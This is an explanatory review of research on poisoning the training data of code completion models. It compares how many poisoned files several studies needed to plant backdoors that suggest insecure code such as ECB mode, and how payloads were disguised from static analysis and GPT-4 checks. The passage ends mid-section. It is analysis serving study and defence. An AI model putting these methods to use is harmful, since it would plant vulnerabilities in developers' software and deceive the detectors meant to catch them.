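# How many poisoned files it takes to backdoor a code completion model

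## What does it mean to poison a code completion model, and how is success counted?

A code completion model is a language model that suggests how source code should continue, based on what a programmer has typed so far. It runs inside the programmer's editor and can suggest anything from the next word to the body of a function. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, is a well-known example. These models learn from very large collections of code, mostly from public repositories, the online folders where programmers store and share their projects. Anyone can open a repository, so an attacker can publish poisoned files, which are written to change what a model suggests after training on them. An attacker can use them to make the model suggest insecure code to other people.

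Several research groups have published numbers for how many poisoned files it takes to backdoor a code completion model. They count both files and successes differently, so you need to know what each group counted before comparing the numbers.

### From public code to a trained model

A code completion model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens before it. For each token x_t in the data, training lowers −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), which raises the probability of that token. Nobody marks the code as good or bad. If an insecure option follows a certain kind of line in many files, the model becomes more likely to suggest that option after such a line, whether careless programmers or an attacker wrote the files.

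Developers often train a code completion model in two stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad grounding in text and code, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of files. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, in *TROJANPUZZLE* (2024), started from CodeGen-Multi, a model that Salesforce had already trained on ordinary text and six programming languages, and fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files from GitHub. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) uses a similar set-up, mixing poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones. Commercial models are trained on much more data. *Mellum* (2025) describes a completion model from the software company JetBrains. The model's training data came from several public code collections and additional fresh open-source code, sampled repeatedly to reach about 4 trillion tokens, which is too much for any team to read by hand.

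Outsiders can influence a code completion model's training data because they write it. Schuster, Song and colleagues point out in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) that these models learn from thousands of repositories, and that each repository's owner can add or change files at will. Model developers tend to select repositories by popularity, but this offers little protection because users can inflate the ratings.

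SC World's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes a campaign that urges website operators to steer AI crawlers towards code with subtle logic errors, in order to make models worse across the board. In the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, this would be availability poisoning, which degrades a model indiscriminately and which developers can usually detect by watching its ordinary performance scores. The attacks on code completion are more selective. Schuster and colleagues trained a completion model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on data that included their poisoned files. Its top five suggestions for ordinary completions included the correct answer 92.6–92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

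### Adding files versus altering the model

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model poisoning requires much more access, such as control of the training server or of the editor plug-in that carries the model.

Schuster and colleagues tested both model poisoning and data poisoning with the same poisoned files. They did model poisoning by fine-tuning a trained model on the poisoned files alone, and data poisoning by adding the files to the full training corpus and training a model on all of it. One test case was software that turns a password into an encryption key, which is insecure if it runs too few rounds of scrambling. The GPT-2 system's first suggestion was an insecure number of rounds in 100% of test files after model poisoning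 and in 77.4% after data poisoning.

The question of how many files an attacker needs applies to data poisoning, where the poisoned files are mixed with other people's code and both their number and their share of the total might limit the attack. Someone who already controls the model can train it on only poisoned files for as long as necessary.

Fine-tuning occurs on both sides of this distinction, which can be confusing. In the experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, the victim fine-tunes the model on files collected from public sources, and the attacker only contributes some of those files. This is data poisoning, even though the model is compromised during fine-tuning.

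### Trigger, payload and backdoor

Suppose a programmer is writing code to encrypt customer records with AES, a standard cipher. AES works on fixed-size blocks of data, and the programmer has to choose a mode, the rule for handling successive blocks. ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of data produce identical ciphertext, and an eavesdropper learns something about the contents. CBC mode avoids this by chaining the blocks. In one project that Schuster and colleagues examined, the clean GPT-2 system gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8% at the point where the programmer chooses the mode. After they poisoned the model directly, the probability of ECB rose to 100%.

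In this example, the trigger is the point where a programmer chooses an encryption mode. The payload, which Schuster and colleagues call the bait, is ECB. The backdoor is the model's learned tendency to suggest ECB at that point while behaving normally elsewhere.

Some researchers would not use the word backdoor here. In the slides for their talk, Schuster and colleagues say that "these are not backdoors", because the attacker never touches the victim's code and the trigger arises by itself during ordinary programming. NIST's glossary is consistent with this narrower usage, since it describes a backdoor pattern as something a person inserts into an input or does to it. Aghakhani and colleagues nonetheless discuss Schuster and colleagues' attack as a backdoor attack, and this wider usage is now standard in the literature. Triggers now range from natural coding situations to set phrases. *An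 LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed comment in some tests and an ordinary import line in others. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is a style of formatting code.

The type of trigger affects what a researcher can measure. Yan and colleagues could give the model the same unfinished file with and without the trigger phrase and compare the number of payloads. If the trigger is the point where the code chooses a cipher mode, researchers can't remove it from the test, so the natural comparison is with a clean model.

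### Poisoned files, base files and the poisoning rate

People mix up three quantities when they discuss how much poison an attack needs: the number of poisoned files, the number of base files, and the poisoning rate. Base files are the original code files from which an attacker makes one or more poisoned copies. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned files divided by the total number of files in the training or fine-tuning set.

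Aghakhani and colleagues made 16 poisoned copies of each of 10 base files. This put 160 poisoned files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000, a poisoning rate of 0.2%. It is also correct to count only the 10 distinct base files, which gives a rate of 0.0125%.

TROJANPUZZLE, the main attack in the study, needs the copies because it leaves part of the payload out of the poisoned files. In each copy, the same random text fills both the gap in the payload and a matching spot in a phrase elsewhere in the file, and this text changes from copy to copy. The model learns from this to carry text over from the phrase into the payload. When a programmer's own code later contains the phrase with the real missing part in it, the model can copy that part and suggest the whole payload. The study compares TROJANPUZZLE with two simpler attacks, SIMPLE, which puts the payload in plain code, and COVERT, which puts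 it in comments. Neither needs copies, but Aghakhani and colleagues used 16 of each file anyway to keep the totals equal. They remark that a real attacker might do better with more base files than with duplicates. SIMPLE's 160 files therefore hold no more information than the 10 files they were copied from.

Yan and colleagues also report 160 poisoned files in 80,000, the same 0.2% rate as the earlier study, but their design is different. They used 20 base files, made seven insecure copies of each, and added the 20 originals unchanged, which makes 140 files with the payload and 20 without. Base files make up 0.025% of the set, twice the share in the earlier study, and files with the payload make up 0.175%.

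Which of these numbers matters depends on the purpose. If a developer removes near-duplicates before training, the number of poisoned files left may be closer to the base-file count. The poisoning rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 160 files are 0.2% of the 80,000 in the fine-tuning set, but CodeGen-Multi had already been trained on far more code, so they would be a much smaller fraction of all its training data.

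### Top-1 rate, confidence and attack@k

Schuster and colleagues mostly report two measures. The top-1 rate is the share of test cases in which the payload is the model's first suggestion. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the payload, averaged over the test cases. Their simulated editor first discards completions that make no sense at that point in the code and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so confidence is the payload's probability relative to the remaining completions only.

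Poisoning can raise the top-1 rate much more than it raises confidence. In the password case above, data poisoning lifted the top-1 rate from 0.6% to 77.4%, while confidence rose only from 8.0% to 24.5%. The shortlist in that test contained every number in the model's vocabulary, so the probability was spread over many candidates, and about a quarter of it was often enough for first place. Another reported measure is how often the payload appears among the top five suggestions. It is of little use for ECB, because the clean GPT-2 system already listed ECB in its top five in 100% of cases.

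Aghakhani and colleagues use a different measure, attack@k, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the model's first k suggestions contains the payload. For each of four vulnerabilities, they set aside 40 real files and cut each one off just before the security-relevant line to make a prompt. The model completed every prompt 50 times at each of three temperatures (a higher temperature makes its suggestions more varied). The study reports the best result of the three temperatures. A programmer would normally get only the temperature the vendor had chosen, so the published figure somewhat favors the attacker.

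With 40 prompts, one prompt more or less moves a single result by 2.5 percentage points. If the true rate were 20%, chance alone would give a standard error of about 6 points. The headline averages are steadier because they pool 480 results across four vulnerabilities and three rounds of fine-tuning, but those results come from only 160 different prompts.

Attack@k also has to be compared with a baseline, because a model can produce the target weakness without being poisoned. Before poisoning, the model did so within ten suggestions for 12.5% of the prompts on path traversal, a flaw that lets outsiders read files they should not reach. It never did so for two of the other vulnerabilities.

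A top-1 rate and an attack@k are not directly comparable, because the same model can score very low on one and very high on the other. Consider a hypothetical model that, at every prompt, gives the payload a probability of 30% and the secure alternative 70%. Its top-1 rate is 0%, because the secure option always ranks first. Its confidence in the payload is 30%, and its attack@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

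The tests also differ in their prompts and in what they count as success. Schuster and colleagues inserted the code to be completed at random places in existing files and asked for a single item, such as a mode or a number. Aghakhani and colleagues used prompts from real code, required a longer payload, and did not count other insecure code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, the "attack success rate" is the share of target prompts for which the model generates the attacker's code. This is closer to attack@k, but a reader still has to check how many suggestions each prompt was allowed.

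### What an attack@k figure hides

Attack@k measures how often at least one of k suggestions contains the payload, not how often a typical suggestion does. If every suggestion, at every prompt, had the same independent chance p of containing the payload, attack@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k. Under that assumption, TROJANPUZZLE's average attack@10 of 20.42% implies a p of about 2.3% and an attack@50 of about 68%.

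The measured attack@50 was 38.54%, which is much too low for the assumption of equal chances to be right. When some prompts are easy for the attacker and others nearly impossible, the easy ones succeed within the first ten tries and the next forty add little. For example, a payload with about a 7% chance per suggestion at 40% of the prompts, and no chance at the rest, would produce both measured figures. The real pattern is surely messier than two groups. The chances vary partly by vulnerability. The attacks in this study did best on path traversal and the unsafe loading of data files, and did poorly on cross-site scripting, in which a web page ends up running an attacker's script.

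Yan and colleagues' counts show the clustering within a single vulnerability. They drew ten suggestions for each of 40 prompts, and in one test of SIMPLE, 154 of the 400 suggestions contained the payload. Those 154 came from at most 22 prompts, whereas an even spread would have reached nearly all 40. The affected prompts therefore produced an average of at least seven insecure suggestions out of ten.

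## How many poisoned files did the three main studies use, and how often did they work?

The earliest of the three main studies put about 4,000 poisoned files into one model's training data. The two later studies each used 160 poisoned files and fine-tuned a model that could already write code. The attacks worked in anywhere from none to all of the test cases, depending on the model, the payload and the trigger.

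### About 4,000 files in 2,800 repositories

Schuster and colleagues took 3,400 of the most popular Python repositories from a 2020 archive of GitHub. They trained two completion models on 2,800 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. One model used the GPT-2 design, and the other was their own build of Pythia, an older kind of network that had powered an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. Pythia predicts only the named parts of a software module, such as an encryption mode. It can't suggest a number, so the researchers left it out of the password test.

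The researchers used three payloads: ECB mode, an outdated version of SSL (the protocol that protects web connections), and too few rounds of password scrambling. For each payload they made 800 files containing the insecure choice. For ECB and SSL they added another 800 files each with harmless uses of the same module, to keep the model accurate on that module. They combined all the sets into one training corpus. The sets add up to 4,000 poisoned files for GPT-2, including 2,400 with a payload, and 3,200 for Pythia, including 1,600 with a payload. The true totals may be slightly lower because the researchers dropped any file that failed to parse.

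The study doesn't give the number of files in the corpus, so the poisoning rate can only be estimated. Among the 300 test repositories, the 200 or so with more than ten files averaged 94 files each. If the training repositories were similar, the corpus held roughly 200,000 files and about 2% of them were poisoned, which would be ten times the rate in the later studies.

To test the models, the researchers inserted triggers into up to 1,500 real files from the test repositories. GPT-2's top-1 rate rose from 0% to 100% for ECB, from 2.2% to 90.5% for the old SSL version, and from 0.6% to 77.4% for weak password hashing. Training made only one pass over the corpus, so seeing each of 800 insecure examples once was enough for the model to rank ECB first in every test.

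Pythia was harder to poison, even though its training passed over the corpus 30 times. Its top-1 rate reached 39.5% for SSL but stayed at 0% for ECB. The ECB files still raised the share of cases in which ECB appeared among Pythia's top five suggestions from 72.8% to 91.8%. The same recipe and number of files had complete success on the other model.

The attacks did not reduce overall accuracy. After poisoning, Pythia's top five suggestions included the correct answer 88.5–88.8% of the time, against 88.5% for the clean model, and GPT-2's accuracy was just as stable. But on other, harmless completions from the attacked modules, top-1 accuracy fell from 60% to 50% for the encryption module and from 41% to 29% for SSL. A developer who looked closely at those modules might have noticed the drop.

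### Aiming at one project

Schuster and colleagues also tried to make the payload appear only in one chosen project. The insecure files contained text typical of that project, and matching secure files taught the model to suggest the safe option everywhere else. For GPT-2 this took far more files: 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure ones for each project. They targeted three projects at once in each model, one per payload, using about 18,000 poisoned files in total.

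These attacks worked less well than the untargeted ones, and they also affected projects they weren't aimed at. ECB became the first suggestion in 49.5% of cases in the targeted projects and 22.0% elsewhere. For SSL the figures were 46.3% and 25.0%, and for password hashing 37.7% and 25.4%. Model poisoning was much better at confining the effect to the targeted projects, with ECB first in 73.6% of cases there and 0.3% elsewhere. Presumably the task is harder to learn from a mixed corpus, because the model has to learn which projects to target as well as what to suggest. Pythia again behaved differently. It never put ECB first, but it suggested the old SSL version first in 96.7% of cases in the targeted projects and 11.7% elsewhere, with only 800 insecure files per project.

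### 160 files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000

Aghakhani and colleagues used the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen-Multi. They fine-tuned a separate model for each attack on each vulnerability, so each model's 160 poisoned files all served a single payload. The four vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting, path traversal, unsafe loading of data files, and SQL injection, in which an outsider's input runs as a database command.

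The researchers tested each model after one, two and three passes (epochs) through the fine-tuning set. Averaged over the epochs and the vulnerabilities, attack@10 was 41.88% for SIMPLE, 41.25% for COVERT and 20.42% for TROJANPUZZLE. Attack@50 was 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%, respectively. Moving the payload into comments barely lowered the success rate, while leaving part of it out roughly halved the rate at ten suggestions.

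The unpoisoned model's rates were much lower. On SQL injection, it produced the target weakness for 2.5% of the prompts within ten suggestions and 10% within fifty. On path traversal, the rate was 12.5% for both, and on the other two it was zero. The average over all four is 3.75% for ten suggestions and about 5.6% for fifty, so most of the success after poisoning was new. But these rates come from the model before any fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on 80,000 clean Python files would have been a better control, since fine-tuning on clean code could also change how often a weakness appears.

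Training on the poisoned files for more epochs did not keep raising the success rate. SIMPLE's average attack@10 was about 43% after the first epoch, 46% after the second and 37% after the third. In a longer run on path traversal, SIMPLE's attack@10 fell from 72.5% after the second epoch to 45% after the tenth, and TROJANPUZZLE's fell from 52.5% to 17.5%. This surprised Aghakhani and colleagues, who had expected the model to fit the poisoned data more closely with each epoch.

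The payload seems to have greatly affected how often the attacks worked. The one for cross-site scripting, where the attacks did poorly, appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers had collected. The payloads for path traversal and unsafe loading, where the attacks did best, appeared 504 and 87 times. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that a payload is harder to teach a model if it was rare in the model's earlier training data. If they are right, an attacker would need more poisoned files for rare code than for common code, but three payloads are weak evidence for this.

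TROJANPUZZLE also requires the programmer's own file to already contain the missing part of the payload. The researchers found it in 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting, but in only 37% of those for SQL injection.

They also tested a version aimed at one developer, using only path traversal. They added a line naming a particular author to every poisoned file and included the original secure files. After three epochs, attack@50 was 75% for SIMPLE, 70% for COVERT and 45% for TROJANPUZZLE. All the test prompts contained the author line, so these figures can't show whether the attack also affected other developers, as it had in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

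### 160 files with an explicit trigger

Yan and colleagues presented CODEBREAKER at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024. Like SIMPLE, it puts the payload in working code, but a language model first rewrites the payload so that detectors no longer recognize it. Its three versions are designed to get past static analysis (scanning code for known insecure patterns without running it), GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

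The model, the number of poisoned files and the poisoning rate are the same as in the earlier study. The main test was on cross-site scripting, with a fixed comment as the trigger. Each cell below gives the results after one, two and three epochs.

| Attack | Prompts with an insecure suggestion (of 40) | Insecure suggestions (of 400) | Insecure suggestions without the trigger (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
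| SIMPLE | 22, 22, 21 | 154, 162, 154 | 3, 4, 7 |
| COVERT | 9, 11, 7 | 25, 29, 32 | 0, 0, 0 |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 8, 13, 13 | 14, 37, 45 | 3, 3, 1 |
| CODEBREAKER (static analysis) | 25, 23, 18 | 178, 138, 123 | 2, 0, 0 |
| CODEBREAKER (GPT-4) | 23, 20, 19 | 185, 141, 141 | 1, 0, 0 |
| CODEBREAKER (ChatGPT) | 21, 19, 18 | 118, 101, 95 | 1, 0, 0 |

Yan and colleagues report these results differently. They list SIMPLE's result after the first epoch as "154 → 0", and they change all the other with-trigger results for SIMPLE, COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE to zero in the same way. They do this because static analysis or GPT-4 recognizes the insecure code in those suggestions, so a user who scans all of the model's output would catch it. The zeros reasonably reflect detection, not whether the poisoning worked. The model did produce 154 insecure suggestions, and a programmer without a scanner would have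 seen them. By the counts before they were changed to zero, SIMPLE and CODEBREAKER were about equally effective.

COVERT did much worse here than SIMPLE, although Aghakhani and colleagues had found that the two performed equally well. The gap depends on the vulnerability. In a second test, the payload switched off certificate checks, which confirm that a program has connected to the right server. Averaged over three epochs, SIMPLE succeeded on 75% of prompts, COVERT on 73%, TROJANPUZZLE on 84% and the three versions of CODEBREAKER on 48–73%.

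An ordinary import line, which loads a software library, was a less reliable trigger than the comment. In the cross-site scripting test, models with such triggers also gave insecure suggestions for up to 16 of the 40 prompts that lacked the trigger. Further fine-tuning reduced this to between five and eight prompts by the third epoch. In the certificate test, using a very common import line as the trigger cut SIMPLE's average success rate from 75% of prompts to 46%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to competing examples in the clean data, where they estimate that more than 700 files contained the same line and used it safely.

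In a third test, the payload opened a server to connections from any network. With an import line as the trigger, SIMPLE's model gave 238 insecure suggestions out of 400 when the trigger was present and 241 when it was absent. The poisoning clearly changed what the model suggested, but the trigger made almost no difference, so this was hardly a backdoor in the strict sense. The paper's tables of insecure suggestions have no row for an unpoisoned model, which could have made some of the same 241 suggestions. CODEBREAKER's version designed to evade static analysis still gave 203 insecure suggestions without the trigger, and these can't be explained the same way because an unpoisoned model would be unlikely to produce its rewritten payload.

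### Two versions of the TROJANPUZZLE set-up

The two later studies differ partly because the TROJANPUZZLE design changed. Aghakhani and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2023. According to lecture slides from Northeastern University, "bad" files in that version contained both an explicit trigger and the payload, "good" files contained neither, and the tests covered three vulnerabilities. The summary in UVA Security Research Group's *Uh-oh, there's a new way to poison code models* gives the same 160 files in 80,000, with success rates from 1% to 40%.

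In January 2024 Aghakhani and colleagues posted an update that used the coding situation itself as the trigger, with no added phrase, and removed the good files. The 41.88%, 41.25% and 20.42% above come from this later design, but Yan and colleagues based their main tests on the earlier one.

Yan and colleagues then repeated the cross-site scripting test under the later design, again with 160 poisoned files, but made from 10 base files instead of 20. CODEBREAKER's attack@50, averaged over three epochs, was 39.17% for the version built to evade static analysis, 38.33% for the one built to evade GPT-4 and 40.83% for the one built to evade ChatGPT. When the trigger was a comment, the same three versions had succeeded on 48–55% of prompts within only ten suggestions. The trigger may not explain the whole drop, because the number of base files also changed, but a file count is clearly not very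 informative without the trigger.

These rates look almost identical to TROJANPUZZLE's attack@50 of 38.54%, but that figure averages four vulnerabilities, including easier ones.

### Why the counts are upper bounds

The researchers in all three studies chose the number of files in advance (800, 3,000 or 160) and did not search for the smallest number that works. Each count is therefore an upper bound on what an attacker needs to get the same result in the same set-up. For example, 800 insecure files were enough to make ECB the first suggestion in every GPT-2 test, but 80 might have been enough too. A low success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that an attack needs more files, because a different trigger or more varied base files might help just as much.

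Both later studies also enlarged the fine-tuning set while keeping the same 160 poisoned files, which lowered the poisoning rate. Two side experiments used different numbers of poisoned files, but neither tested how many an attack needs.

In one test, Yan and colleagues mixed all three CODEBREAKER payloads, with 140 insecure files for each and 20 secure files, to see whether the attack would survive if a defender found one payload. After two epochs, the three payloads together appeared in at most 139 of 400 suggestions. In the main test, the payloads designed to evade static analysis and GPT-4 had reached 138 and 141 on their own. Tripling the number of insecure files did not produce more insecure suggestions, which may mean that 140 was already more than enough. This is weak evidence, because the payloads competed with each other and no run tripled the files for a single payload.

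In the other experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues tried to repair a model that already had the path traversal backdoor. They removed 4% of the neurons in part of the network and fine-tuned the rest on 10,000 files. When ten of those files were poisoned, SIMPLE's attack@10 was still 80% after three epochs, compared with 70% when all the files were clean. Ten files helped preserve an existing backdoor, but the experiment doesn't show whether ten could create one.

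The table below lists the main results. The measures differ between studies, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | Model and data | Poisoned files | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, untargeted | GPT-2, 2,800 repositories | About 4,000 for three payloads, 2,400 of them insecure | Not reported, roughly 2% | Top-1: ECB 100%, old SSL 90.5%, weak password hashing 77.4% |
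| Schuster and colleagues, untargeted | Pythia, 2,800 repositories | About 3,200 for two payloads, 1,600 of them insecure | Not reported | Top-1: ECB 0%, old SSL 39.5% |
| Schuster and colleagues, targeted | GPT-2, 2,800 repositories | 6,000 per project, 3,000 of them insecure | Not reported | Top-1 in targeted projects 37.7–49.5%, elsewhere 22.0–25.4% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen-Multi 350M, 80,000 files | 160 from 10 base files | 0.2% | Attack@10, four vulnerabilities: SIMPLE 41.88%, COVERT 41.25%, TROJANPUZZLE 20.42% |
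| Yan and colleagues, comment as trigger | CodeGen-Multi 350M, 80,000 files | 160 from 20 base files, 140 of them insecure | 0.2% | Attack@10, cross-site scripting: SIMPLE 54%, COVERT 23%, TROJANPUZZLE 28%, CODEBREAKER 48–55% |
| Yan and colleagues, coding situation as trigger | CodeGen-Multi 350M, 80,000 files | 160 from 10 base files | 0.2% | Attack@50, cross-site scripting: CODEBREAKER 38–41% |

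## Does the number of poisoned files matter, or their share of the data?

The 160 poisoned files in the two later studies made up 0.2% of a fine-tuning set of 80,000. Many training sets are far larger, so attackers and defenders need to know whether success depends on the number of poisoned files or their share of the data. In a set of 8 million files, an attacker would need 16,000 poisoned ones if the share matters, but still only 160 if the number does.

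The share of poisoned files could matter because every clean file shifts the model's parameters a little, and enough of these shifts might undo what the model learned from the poisoned files. But most clean files have nothing to do with the trigger, and a large model may be able to store one more association without losing it, in which case the number of poisoned files would matter instead.

Researchers can test this by adding clean files while keeping the poisoned files fixed. If the share matters, the attack should succeed less often, as it would with fewer poisoned files. If only the number matters, it should succeed as often as before.

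### Diluting the 160 files

Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files, which halved the poisoning rate to 0.1%. Average attack@10 fell from 41.88% to 36.25% for SIMPLE, from 41.25% to 34.79% for COVERT and from 20.42% to 20.0% for TROJANPUZZLE. They also tested 240,000 files, a rate of 0.067%, but only for path traversal. The best attack@10 over three epochs was 80% for COVERT and 55% for TROJANPUZZLE, the same as with 80,000 files. For SIMPLE it fell from 80% to 77.5%, a difference of one prompt out of 40.

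Aghakhani and colleagues found this unsurprising, because large language models are known to memorize rare items in their training data. The drops of about six points for SIMPLE and COVERT could reflect a small real effect or chance.

The test covers a narrow range, because the clean data at most tripled. It also did not include a run with 80 poisoned files in 80,000. If 160 files were already more than enough to backdoor the model, halving their share might make little difference even if the share is what matters.

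The same study also tested a model with 2.7 billion parameters instead of 350 million on the original 80,000 files. Average attack@10 was 35.42% for SIMPLE, 34.58% for COVERT and 18.54% for TROJANPUZZLE, slightly lower than for the small model, so an almost eightfold increase in size gave little protection. The larger model also kept its general coding ability better. After three epochs, the poisoned versions solved about 34% of the problems in a standard programming test within 50 attempts, compared with 31.71% for a model fine-tuned on clean files.

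### 250 documents at every size

The widest test of dilution comes from research outside code completion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of the eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and they ran each combination three times.

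Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers counted the attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

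The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Since 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough at every model size, the number needed grew by at most a factor of 2.5, while the training data grew more than fortyfold, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If the attack required a fixed share of the data, the number of documents needed would have grown just as much as the data.

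Larger models learn more from each example, which might have hidden some effect of dilution. But 250 poisoned documents also worked when the data for the two smaller models grew fourfold and their size stayed the same.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer English questions in German after a trigger. This attack needed somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, a hundredfold increase in data would have required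 a hundred times as many poisoned examples.

The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results. With b poisoned examples in a set of n, the success rate S is roughly

S = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Solving for b gives

b = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/S)] / ln(1/0.9)

The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate thus grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For 80% success, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

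### Why insecure code may be different

These backdoors made models output gibberish or German, or comply with harmful requests, but none made a model write insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive realistic safety training, though a small simulation of it made the backdoors much less successful.

For code completion, the type of trigger may matter even more. Souly and colleagues used artificial phrases that clean text would almost never contain. Their Llama tests included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was supposed to refuse, but always as many of these as poisoned examples, so only the unrelated data grew. When the trigger is a natural coding situation, adding clean data also adds files in which programmers handle that situation securely.

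The number of poisoned files may matter for some triggers and their share of the data for others, depending on whether clean files also contain the trigger followed by the secure option. For a rough calculation, suppose a model learns only how often each option follows the trigger. There are P poisoned files and n clean files, and a fraction c of the clean files contain the trigger followed by the secure option. The model then gives the payload a probability of P/(P + cn). If c is zero, the amount of clean data has no effect and only the number of poisoned files matters. If c is above zero and n is large, the result depends on P/n, which is nearly the poisoning rate.

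The counts in Aghakhani and colleagues' study allow an estimate of c. In a part of their collection with roughly 246,000 files, they found 88 files with the secure option for path traversal and 1,345 with the one for cross-site scripting. A random set of 80,000 files would contain about 30 of the first and 440 of the second. Even in the set of 240,000, the 160 poisoned files would outnumber the secure path traversal examples by almost two to one. The longest dilution test thus used the vulnerability with the fewest competing examples. A set of 8 million files would contain about 2,900 secure path traversal examples, and the formula would put the payload's probability at only about 5%.

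Real models use much more context than this, so these figures aren't predictions. For instance, unsafe loading of data files was one of the easier targets even though it had 862 secure examples. But the calculation is a reason not to assume that 160 files would work in a set of any size.

Other experiments give this idea mixed support. In the certificate test described earlier, a common import line was a less effective trigger for SIMPLE than a comment, apparently because many clean files used the line safely. But in the cross-site scripting test, Yan and colleagues found that SIMPLE succeeded more often with an ordinary import line (26 to 32 of the 40 prompts) than with the comment (21 or 22).

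*Poison with Style* reports a problem with competing examples in a newer code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Its main training sets held 13,638 to 32,706 samples per weakness, about half of them poisoned. Because the attack is model poisoning, these counts don't show the minimum needed for data poisoning.

The researchers also trained the model to recognize formatting style, using more than 100,000 real code samples divided equally among five styles. About 20,000 of these would have had the trigger style followed by ordinary code. When the researchers trained on the style samples and the poisoned samples together, the model behaved like the unpoisoned original, even with thousands of poisoned samples. They attributed this to the imbalance between poisoned and benign samples, and solved it by training on the style samples first and the poisoned samples afterwards. The model then wrote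 vulnerable code for 35–95% of triggered prompts from real scripts relevant to each weakness.

### Twenty poisoned samples in a growing set of code

Competing examples can't explain every failure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, studied code summarization, in which a model describes what a piece of code does. They poisoned Java functions so that a trigger in the code would make the model give a fixed, harmless-sounding description. They tested three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, and three kinds of trigger: a fixed line of code that never runs, a line varied by simple rules, and a comment written by a language model.

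With 10,000 training samples, poisoning 0.01% of them never worked. But that is only one sample, so the result is weak evidence about low rates in larger sets. At 0.1%, or ten samples, the success rate exceeded 80% in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger. Most of the increase in success rate came between three and nine poisoned samples.

The researchers then put 20 poisoned samples into much larger sets, on the reasoning that one poisoned repository could plausibly contribute that many.

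| Model and trigger | 10 in 10,000 (0.1%) | 20 in 300,000 (0.007%) | 20 in 454,451 (0.004%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fixed | Over 80% | 83% | 2% |
| CodeT5, rule-based | Over 80% | 52% | 14% |
| CodeT5, model-written | Over 80% | Under 2% | 0% |
| CodeT5+, fixed | Over 80% | 61% | 3% |
| CodeT5+, rule-based | Over 80% | 10% | 0.2% |
| CodeT5+, model-written | Over 80% | 49% | 0.02% |
| PLBART, fixed | Over 80% | 0% | Not tested |
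| PLBART, rule-based | Over 80% | 0% | Not tested |
| PLBART, model-written | 9% | 0% | Not tested |

The paper's abstract describes 20 poisoned samples in 454,451 as successfully implanting backdoors. This is true only in a weak sense, since the success rates were between 0% and 14.1%. The result for 300,000 samples is much stronger, but only for some models and triggers.

Neither the number of poisoned samples nor their share of the data explains these results by itself. At the same share of 0.01%, one sample in 10,000 did nothing, while 20 in 200,000 worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with all three triggers. Results also varied with the same number of samples, since 20 often worked among 300,000 but nearly always failed among 454,451. PLBART learned the backdoor from ten samples in 10,000 but not from 20 in 100,000.

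Some of the variation may be chance. The rule-based trigger on CodeT5 succeeded 10% of the time with 250,000 samples and 52% with 300,000, though dilution should have lowered the rate. But all six combinations tested on the full set did poorly, so dilution probably had an effect. The fixed trigger was a line of dead code that normal programs would rarely contain. With so few poisoned samples, clean data may weaken a backdoor even if it is unrelated to the trigger.

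### Close to the minimum, luck matters

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of samples affects an attack at very low poisoning rates. They mainly used CodeBERT, an older and fairly small code model, and none of their three tasks was code completion. In each task they varied the number of poisoned samples in a training set of fixed size, so number and share changed together. The results therefore can't separate the effects of the two, but they do show how suddenly an attack can start to fail.

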